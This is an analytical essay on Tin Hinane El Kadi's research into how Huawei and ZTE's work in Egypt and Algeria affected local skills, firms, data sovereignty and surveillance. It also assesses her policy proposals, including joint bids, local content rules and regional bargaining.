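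Huawei employs an estimated 1,000 people in Egypt and about half as many in Algeria, about 70 percent of them local. Local staff at Huawei and ZTE rated their training at around 4 out of 5, and many young engineers had joined for the chance to learn. The training continues throughout their careers, with compulsory tests.

Few local staff take what they learn to local firms. About 80 percent of the local staff El Kadi asked said they would leave for a foreign competitor or a job abroad. Foreign equipment makers pay more than most local firms can afford, so engineers tend to move between Huawei, ZTE, Ericsson, Nokia and Cisco. Officials in both countries also worried about losing engineers to Europe and the United States.

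Few locals reach top positions at the Chinese firms either. At the time of the fieldwork, Chinese nationals ran Huawei and ZTE in both countries, while locals ran Ericsson, Nokia and Cisco. Chinese managers told El Kadi that Chinese staff knew the company's way of working and could finish projects faster.

El Kadi has become a little more hopeful about management skills. In an earlier version of this research, published in 2024, she concluded that Huawei and ZTE had created no meaningful learning opportunities for local firms. In the 2025 thesis she calls the opportunities "limited" and reports growing managerial spillovers. Wages in China are rising, so the two companies are hiring more local middle managers, and some former employees have used Chinese management methods in their own businesses.

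It is plausible that the deals spread skills to local firms, but the evidence is thin. Promoting an Egyptian manager inside Huawei is localisation, and it becomes a spillover only when the manager's expertise reaches a local firm. El Kadi finds that moves from Huawei to local firms are rare. She cites only one interview for the claim that former employees found the Chinese methods useful in their own firms.

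### Suppliers and customers

Huawei and ZTE hire local subcontractors, often for many years, to lay cables and put up towers. They train these firms mostly in health and safety. The technical training covers how to install, maintain and repair one company's equipment. Most of the components come from China, as they did at the Algiers phone factory. Subcontractors can therefore become very good at installing Huawei antennas without learning how to make them.

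Customers face a similar limit. Their contracts require the seller to teach them how to operate and maintain the network, but a ZTE engineer in Algiers told El Kadi that customers got "just about 50 or 60 per cent of information". The engineer said ZTE wanted to keep control of its technology and keep customers dependent on its maintenance services. Customers said the manuals often came only in Mandarin. The percentage is one person's guess, but other local engineers at Huawei and ZTE also said they deliberately told customers as little as possible.

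It's less clear how much more the local firms could have learned. In research on Ghana, Auffray and Fu found that local firms' weak capacity to absorb knowledge was a major obstacle, but the subcontractors El Kadi interviewed said they could have handled more than they got. They were judging themselves, however, and she also describes outdated university courses and weak research in both countries, so the poor results are partly due to domestic problems. A former Egyptian finance minister told her that the government couldn't afford to invest in higher education and had to rely on foreign universities and companies.

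Local firms also complained that governments set technical requirements for public contracts so high that only multinationals could bid. The winner then gave small parts of the work to local subcontractors and kept most of the value. An Algerian manager said the requirements often went well beyond what a project needed. Algérie Télécom held no public tender for the home fibre network.

Officials at Egypt's telecoms regulator gave another explanation for the absence of local firms from state data centre projects, saying the firms lacked "business drive". They may be partly right. But a firm that never wins a large contract can't gain the experience that large contracts require, and governments and state companies wrote the rules.

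### Academies and certificates

Huawei works with universities far more than its competitors do. According to El Kadi, it had more than 200 academies across Africa by 2024 and had trained over 15,000 students. El Kadi writes in the *Unpacking* article that Huawei has set up five laboratories at Algerian universities under a 2021 agreement with the higher education ministry.

In Egypt, Huawei and three ministries launched the ICT Talent Bank in 2019. They planned to open 100 academies, train 200 instructors and 1,200 engineers, and certify 4,000 people. El Kadi doesn't say how many of these targets they met, but Egyptian graduates of the academies told her that the teaching was good and would help them find work.

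Huawei also has a commercial reason to teach. Cisco's certificates, which show that an engineer can run Cisco equipment, have long been the industry standard. They cost $200 to $600, and Huawei's cost $100 to $500. During the pandemic Huawei made its certificates free while Cisco only halved its prices, so many students chose Huawei. Huawei also gives expensive equipment to universities that certify many students, and it has paid for Cisco-qualified dealers to convert to its own products.

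ZTE, which is partly state-owned, does much less of this. If the academies were mainly a tool of Chinese diplomacy, one would expect ZTE to run more of them. The difference supports El Kadi's view that the two companies mostly follow commercial aims.

Algerian universities have seen the risk of depending on one company. The director of an ICT department told El Kadi that company certificates were recommended but optional, and that Algerian courses avoided training students on a single system. However, a department has little control over which certificate its students choose when one is free.

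El Kadi argues that students trained on Huawei systems don't gain skills they can transfer to other companies' equipment. That seems too strong. Huawei and Cisco routers use different commands, but she also writes that both companies' courses teach similar skills, such as configuring and securing networks. An engineer who understands how a network works can learn new commands. Retraining all of a phone operator's engineers at once is much more expensive, so lock-in is a bigger problem for the operator than for any one engineer.

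### How lock-in builds up

When many engineers know Huawei's systems, employers find its equipment easier to run and buy more of it, which gives more students a reason to earn Huawei certificates. In this way, a company's technical standards, the rules that let pieces of equipment work together, can become the norm without any official body adopting them.

During a first-year internship at a large state-owned company, an Algerian student saw equipment from several makers. By the student's final year, most of the company's equipment was Huawei's. Training may not have caused the change, because low prices and Chinese loans could have had the same effect.

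Algeria's home fibre network is a clearer case. Huawei builds a fault detector into its equipment, which finds broken cables remotely and can cut maintenance costs by 30 to 40 percent. This is useful in such a large country, but the detector works only with other Huawei equipment and software. An Ericsson engineer told El Kadi that the operator would lose the monitoring if it used Ericsson equipment in part of the network. Representatives of Algérie Télécom and other experts said the company had chosen Huawei and ZTE largely because their equipment was already throughout the network and staff knew how to use it.

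El Kadi finds that Ericsson, Nokia and Cisco, like Chinese companies, guard their knowledge, import most of their components and sell systems that work poorly with those of their rivals. If Algeria had bought from Ericsson, it would probably have had more local senior managers but much the same trouble learning to build its own networks.

### Why studies of Huawei disagree

Motolani Agbebi's studies of Huawei in Nigeria, published in 2018 and 2019, are more favourable. She found several cases of trained staff leaving Huawei to join other ventures. She also reported that Huawei had over 500 local partners in its supply chain, many of which it trained. Henry Tugendhat, who did fieldwork in Kenya and Nigeria, was much more critical. He concluded that Huawei limited the transfer of knowledge "by design", and that its training centres served to build a network of technicians, distributors and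 salespeople for its products.

Both studies covered Nigeria, so differences between countries can't fully explain the disagreement. Much of it comes from the different questions the researchers asked. Agbebi asked whether Huawei had ties with local people and firms, and it clearly did. Tugendhat and El Kadi asked whether those ties helped local firms move into more advanced work. A course on repairing Huawei routers passes Agbebi's test and may well get someone a better job, but it does little for a local firm that wants to make routers.

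The choice of interviewees probably matters too. Agbebi relied on 29 interviews with Huawei staff and people trained by the company, who were likely to speak well of it. El Kadi also interviewed Huawei's competitors and local firms that felt shut out of contracts, both of which had reasons to criticize it.

Agbebi saw trained staff join other ventures, while Tugendhat and El Kadi found that they mostly moved between multinationals. El Kadi's 80 percent figure is based on what people said they would do, so a survey that followed former employees would be better evidence. She acknowledges that learning complex technology can take decades, and that her fieldwork may have been too early to see all the results.

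### Data at home, with Huawei in charge

Both governments want data localisation, partly for security and partly because they hope local data centres will create local business. El Kadi calls the result "data localisation without infrastructural control". The data stays in the country, but a foreign company runs the machines and software that store and process it.

Egypt's 2020 data protection law requires a licence to send personal data abroad. Egyptian data centre firms told El Kadi that the country was moving towards keeping all government, energy and financial data at home. But keeping data in the country can bring little control, as the National Research Centre's switch to Huawei in 2017 had already shown. The centre had a team of 11 engineers and its own system spread over 16 buildings, but it couldn't keep its best people because multinationals paid more. Huawei promoted the replacement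 system partly by saying that staff would need less skill to run it.

Egyptian engineers at Huawei told El Kadi that the company had continuous access to the data in systems it ran. A new employee in Cairo described cleaning and analysing clients' data for them. El Kadi found no evidence that Huawei had exploited data from the research centre or from Sonatrach, which had made the same switch. She is concerned that both now depend on Huawei's software to manage their own data.

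Sonatrach had a sensible reason to hand over the work. Its five data centres couldn't share their load, and staff sometimes had to move data between departments in Excel spreadsheets. Huawei offered to fix these problems, but Sonatrach gave up the chance to learn how to fix them itself, and local firms didn't get the business.

The Algerian government made a similar choice in 2024, when it ordered a data centre for its High Commission for Digitalisation from Huawei without a tender. President Abdelmadjid Tebboune's office justified this by citing an urgent need to strengthen digital sovereignty. Algerian cloud companies could have benefited from the work. They told El Kadi that their permits last seven years at most, that the regulator can withdraw them without explanation, and that the international certificates customers expect are very expensive.

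In 2021 Senegal's president, Macky Sall, told his government to move all state data and platforms from foreign servers to a data centre that Huawei had built. El Kadi puts the Chinese loan for the centre at 46 billion CFA francs, or about $78 million. Niang (2025), in *Chinese Huawei Group and the Building of Senegalese Digital Grammar*, gives a figure of $85 million for a project that also extended the government's network.

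In her Global Economic Governance Programme interview, El Kadi warns that such a move can leave a state open to spying by its supplier. She cites a 2018 Le Monde investigation, which reported that confidential data from the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters went to Shanghai every night. She adds that American intelligence services have also used US technology companies to spy. Storing data at home brings it under the country's own laws, but those laws offer little protection if the company running the servers can copy it.

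### Control for the state

Data localisation also gives a government more power over its own citizens. The privacy rules in Egypt's data law do not apply to the bodies most likely to watch Egyptians: the presidency, the defence and interior ministries and the intelligence service. El Kadi concludes that Algeria and Egypt both expanded their capacity for surveillance but fell short on sovereignty and economic development.

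As with Egypt's blocked websites, this agency belongs to the rulers, and it may leave some of the people they govern much worse off.

Senegal's Safe City programme, part of Huawei's work in the country, has installed nearly 500 cameras with facial recognition software in 13 cities. Niang, who teaches at Cheikh Anta Diop University in Dakar, writes that the authorities relied heavily on this technology to arrest opponents during the political crisis of 2021 to 2024. Police arrested 2,000 members of Pastef, then the main opposition party, in those years, though Niang doesn't say how many the cameras helped to identify. Pastef came to power in March 2024 and now controls the cameras. According to Niang, Senegal had held no public debate by October 2025 about their use against political opponents.

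## What does El Kadi recommend, and could it work?

El Kadi wants African governments to adopt digital industrial policies, meaning state measures that build up domestic digital firms, skills and research. Her proposals mostly address the failures she found in Algeria and Egypt, where engineers moved from one multinational to another, subcontractors learned only to install equipment, and both states came to depend heavily on one supplier. Some of the remedies would be fairly easy to try. The most ambitious is joint bargaining by groups of states, and African governments have so far made little progress on it.

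El Kadi hasn't tested any of these remedies. In her thesis, she acknowledges that there is little evidence on which digital policies work best amid US-China rivalry, and she advises governments to keep their freedom to experiment.

### Pay and training

Few engineers bring their skills to local firms, because the firms can't match the salaries at Huawei or Ericsson. El Kadi suggests that governments give public and private local firms financial incentives to close the pay gap. She especially wants these firms to poach managers, which earlier research has linked to innovation and higher productivity.

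Subsidizing the salaries of engineers who leave multinationals for local firms needn't cost much. For example, if an engineer earns $1,500 a month at a multinational and a local firm can afford $900, paying the difference for two years would cost the state $14,400, or $1.44 million for 100 engineers. But the multinational could raise its own salaries in response, and many engineers would still prefer a job in Europe. An engineer who has run a national network also has little to teach a firm that only lays cables, so the subsidy would work best if local firms had more demanding work to offer.

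In 2024, El Kadi proposed that governments set up dedicated bodies to check the quality of universities' partnerships with companies. These bodies would assess whether the courses pass on useful knowledge or just train students to use and repair one company's products. In her thesis, she puts more weight on the curriculum, which she wants to cover general principles and apply across different companies' systems.

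A simple test would be to give students who trained on Huawei routers an unfamiliar router and see whether they could configure it. A body that ran such tests would be cheap, but it would need the power to turn down free equipment that a poor university might badly want.

El Kadi also recommends Brazil's industrial training service, SENAI, which works closely with employers to design its courses. This is consistent with her warning about company training only if many employers have a say, because a course designed by a single equipment maker will tend to suit that company.

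### How a joint bid would work

El Kadi proposes that governments require foreign and local firms to bid together for big network projects, so that local firms get more than small subcontracts. The partners would have to divide the tasks, agree on what each would earn and set clear terms for technology transfer.

A hypothetical government has $100 million to connect schools and clinics in three regions. The two columns on the right show who would do the work under each type of contract.

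| Task | Value | Usual contract | Joint bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $60 million | Foreign firm | Foreign firm |
| Design and set-up | $24 million | Foreign firm | Foreign firm in region 1, shared equally in region 2, local firm in region 3 |
| Digging and cabling | $16 million | Local subcontractor | Local partner |
| Local firm's total | | $16 million | $28 million |

Local engineers would watch the first design, collaborate on the second and lead the third, while the foreign firm checked their work. The government could hold back part of the foreign firm's fee until the third region's network passed its tests. The local firm could then cite a large project when bidding for the next one.

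The joint bid has limits even if it goes well. The $60 million of equipment still comes from abroad, so local workers don't learn to make routers. If training and slower work added 5 percent to the price, the government would pay $5 million extra to move $12 million of work to the local firm. The extra cost is worthwhile only if the firm gets to use its new skills again. The local partner could also be a well-connected company that takes its share and leaves the foreign firm to do all the work.

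Precise terms would reduce that risk, and Togo has tried to write some. CIGI's *Negotiating Africa’s Digital Partnerships amid Geopolitical Competition* (2024) collects interviews that the Oxford researcher Folashadé Soulé led with African ministers, executives and experts, including El Kadi. Togo's digital minister, Cina Lawson, said in her interview that her government had demanded a road map for knowledge transfer in its contract for a biometric identity system. Lawson wants the supplier to write job descriptions for the Togolese staff who will shadow its experts, and to help choose those staff. She then wants the staff to pass tests on every part of the project and earn internationally recognised certificates.

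An official can check whether someone has passed a test much more easily than whether a general promise of training has been kept. Lawson doesn't say how many people passed, so the example shows better drafting but not yet better results. Togo also had the advantage of World Bank financing for the system. Tied finance leaves less room for a local partner, so joint bids would be easier for Algeria than for Egypt.

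### Local parts and local champions

Based on Huawei's phone factory in Algiers, El Kadi concludes that joint ventures transfer little knowledge unless the host country also has broader local content rules, which require a manufacturer to buy some of its inputs there.

Such rules work only if local firms can supply the inputs, and a strict quota wouldn't have quickly created Algerian battery makers. A government could start with goods that local firms can already make, such as packaging, and raise the requirement as it helps other suppliers improve. This would be slower than Algeria's ban on imported kits, but less likely to close factories.

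El Kadi also wants governments to give promising local technology firms enough finance and some protection from fierce competition, with China as her model. In her interview for the Global Economic Governance Programme, she says the China Development Bank lent Huawei $10 billion in 2004 and twice as much in 2009, which helped the company offer credit to its customers. The Chinese government also adopted policies in the 2000s to promote domestic innovation, because it worried about getting stuck in low-value exports and depending on foreign-controlled networks.

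It would be hard to copy this in North Africa. El Kadi points out that China's champions grew up in a vast home market, which most developing countries don't have. China has around a billion internet users, several times the population of Egypt and Algeria combined. A company that designs network equipment has to spread its research costs over a great many sales, and an Algerian one would soon run out of customers at home. Huawei's gains over Condor after Algeria banned phone imports suggest that protection can also help the wrong firm.

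Cloud services and software for local users are more realistic targets, since a firm can start small and benefit from knowing its customers. El Kadi wants digital policy to serve existing industries too, especially farming, the largest employer in many African countries. Algeria could help its cloud companies at very little cost by giving them longer and more secure permits and letting them compete for state data centres.

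### What trade rules allow

Egypt belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), so it has less freedom than Algeria to favour local products. The WTO's Agreement on Trade-Related Investment Measures generally bars members from making a foreign investor buy local parts. If Egypt required a private phone factory to use Egyptian batteries, another member could challenge the rule. The agreement doesn't ban joint-venture requirements as such.

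The WTO's main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, does, however, let governments favour domestic products that they buy for their own purposes. A separate WTO agreement opens public contracts to foreign bidders, but it binds only the members that have signed it, and Egypt hasn't. A joint-bid rule for a ministry's own network would therefore be much safer legally than a local content rule for a private factory.

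The exception has limits. In 2016 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against India for making solar power developers use Indian-made cells. India argued that the exception applied because the state was buying the electricity, but the judges rejected this because the state wasn't buying the cells themselves. A government that pays a private company for internet service and tells it to use local equipment could have the same problem. It's also unclear how far the exception covers a state-owned operator like Telecom Egypt, which buys equipment in order to sell services to the public.

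Algeria is outside the WTO, but its association agreement with the European Union restricts what it can do. In July 2025 the EU requested arbitration over several Algerian measures, including subsidies that carmakers received only if they used local inputs. Support for salaries and training is the safest option for both countries because it doesn't discriminate against imported goods.

### More than one supplier

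In the thesis, El Kadi advises governments to buy from several companies. This should protect them from price rises, sanctions and political pressure, and give them more bargaining power. Competition does seem to matter, as El Kadi argues that Huawei and ZTE have lowered the cost of getting online in the Middle East and North Africa, partly by competing with European companies.

A second supplier may save money later, but it costs more now. If Huawei's equipment is 20 to 30 percent cheaper than a Western rival's, as El Kadi estimates, buying a third of a network from the rival raises the equipment bill by roughly 8 to 14 percent. Huawei would have to cut its price on the remaining two-thirds by about 13 to 21 percent to offset that increase. These figures exclude the extra cost of training staff on two systems and making the systems work together.

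A government could limit the cost by giving each supplier a separate region, or by using a second supplier only for the parts that would be hardest to replace. The choice of second supplier also matters. Algérie Télécom already uses both Huawei and ZTE for home fibre, which may help it get lower prices but offers little protection if American sanctions target Chinese companies generally. Togo uses open-source software where it can. Anyone can inspect and adapt this software, so the government can change contractors without replacing the whole system.

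### Bargaining as a bloc

A large supplier can do without one small country's business. El Kadi thinks smaller and landlocked economies have much to gain from bargaining through regional blocs, and she has recommended regional cooperation since at least 2022. In practice, states could buy together or adopt the same rules.

Buying together would give suppliers one big contract to win or lose. It could also make local content more realistic. A battery maker that supplied only Huawei's Algiers plant could have sold at most 360,000 batteries a year for new phones. One that supplied phone factories across North Africa might sell millions, which could justify building a battery factory.

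If neighbouring countries had the same rules on data and cybersecurity, a cloud company in Algiers could sell its service in Tunis without redesigning it. It would then have something closer to the large home market that Chinese firms had. Multinationals would also find it harder to avoid strict rules by moving to a neighbouring country.

El Kadi has suggested the European Digital Single Market, the EU's programme to remove barriers to online business between its members, as a possible model for smaller developing countries. It is a much better model for common rules than for joint purchasing, because European telecoms operators still choose and buy their own networks. But the EU has a commission and a court that can enforce its rules, and no African bloc has comparable power over its members.

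El Kadi also sees data localisation as potentially useful, though it is in some tension with a regional market. She told the Global Economic Governance Programme that roughly 33 African governments had put conditions on moving data abroad, and some require companies to keep it in the country. If every state required this, a regional cloud company would need servers in each one. A bloc could instead let data move freely among its members and restrict only what leaves the region, but each government would then have to trust its neighbours with its data.

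That would be difficult in North Africa. El Kadi says tensions between Algeria and Morocco, largely over Western Sahara and Morocco's normalisation of relations with Israel, make a united Maghreb impossible. She calls the Maghreb the least economically integrated region in the world.

She also says that African states compete for technology investment, in some cases in a "race to the bottom". If Algeria requires phone makers to use local parts and Morocco doesn't, they have a good reason to build in Morocco. Both countries might do better if they had the same requirement, but each can gain by dropping it while the other keeps it. An agreement to keep the requirement would need a way to punish a country that dropped it.

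Soulé's project found a similar problem across the continent. Larger countries often negotiate alone with the main digital powers and put attracting investment ahead of a common African position, according to CIGI. Lawson thinks Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa may have enough influence to act alone, while countries like Togo need to unite. She would like the large states to speak for their neighbours, with Nigeria, for example, representing West Africa.

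It isn't clear why Nigeria would agree to negotiate as part of a bloc. The states that would strengthen a bloc can often get a decent deal alone, while those that most need one would add the least to it. Egypt, one of El Kadi's own cases, already has Huawei's regional headquarters and the OpenLab, and might have to share such projects with its neighbours if it negotiated jointly.

Existing institutions have weaknesses too. Smart Africa, an alliance of 36 states working towards a single digital market, helps its members pool resources and gives them model policies. But it is badly placed to lead a hard negotiation with Huawei because it relies on the company's money. Google and Huawei are among its major funders, and CIGI notes that this gives them privileged access to ministers and heads of state.

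### Declarations without joint buying

African governments have at least agreed on more shared goals in 2026. At a summit in Algiers, ministers adopted a declaration on telecoms sovereignty for 2026 to 2030. *Africa Charts New Digital Sovereignty* (Saada, 2026) reports that the declaration's fourteen articles cover connectivity, critical infrastructure, data sovereignty and skills, and provide for a secretariat to coordinate the work. The ministers agreed to send the declaration to the African Union summit for adoption across the continent. In July, ministers at another meeting, in Abuja, committed their governments to policies that promote meaningful connectivity, according to GSMA (2026), the mobile industry's trade body.

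These declarations could lead to common rules, and the planned secretariat would give officials a place to work on those rules. Neither the declarations nor the secretariat seems to include a plan to buy equipment together, and no joint African purchase of telecoms networks is known from 2025 or 2026.

There is a precedent in medicine. During the pandemic, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Export-Import Bank and Mastercard helped create a platform for African governments to buy from vetted manufacturers. CIGI describes it as a way to lower prices by using the continent's combined bargaining power.

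A phone network is much harder to buy this way than a box of masks, because it has to fit what each country already has and needs maintenance for years. States could start with simpler products, such as the modems that households need for fibre broadband. They could also share the prices and training terms in their contracts, since suppliers know what each country pays and its neighbours often don't. This would require governments to be less secretive about their deals, but it wouldn't require Algeria and Morocco to form a union.

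### Advice to Western governments

El Kadi recommends that Western governments base their policies on what developing countries need in infrastructure, finance and training, rather than mainly on countering China. The Clean Network programme put countering China first when it offered loans to replace Chinese equipment.

Soulé's interviews support this advice. CIGI concludes that cooperation with China is growing mainly for lack of viable Western alternatives that meet African needs as well.

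Western governments would still have to decide whose needs count, since rulers and citizens may disagree about surveillance. *Africa's digital edge* (2026), a brief from the EU's security research institute (EUISS), notes growing public concern in Africa about Chinese-style surveillance and the transfer of data to China. Western governments could miss this concern if they talk only to ministers. El Kadi recommends working with local stakeholders more broadly.

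Western lenders could also make her other proposals more affordable. They could help a country pay for a second supplier when it next expands its network, rather than pay it to remove Huawei equipment that works. They could also fund independent training for the engineers who will run both systems. They would have to accept that Huawei might keep most of the network, and they would need to press their own companies, which also guard their knowledge, to offer proper training terms.
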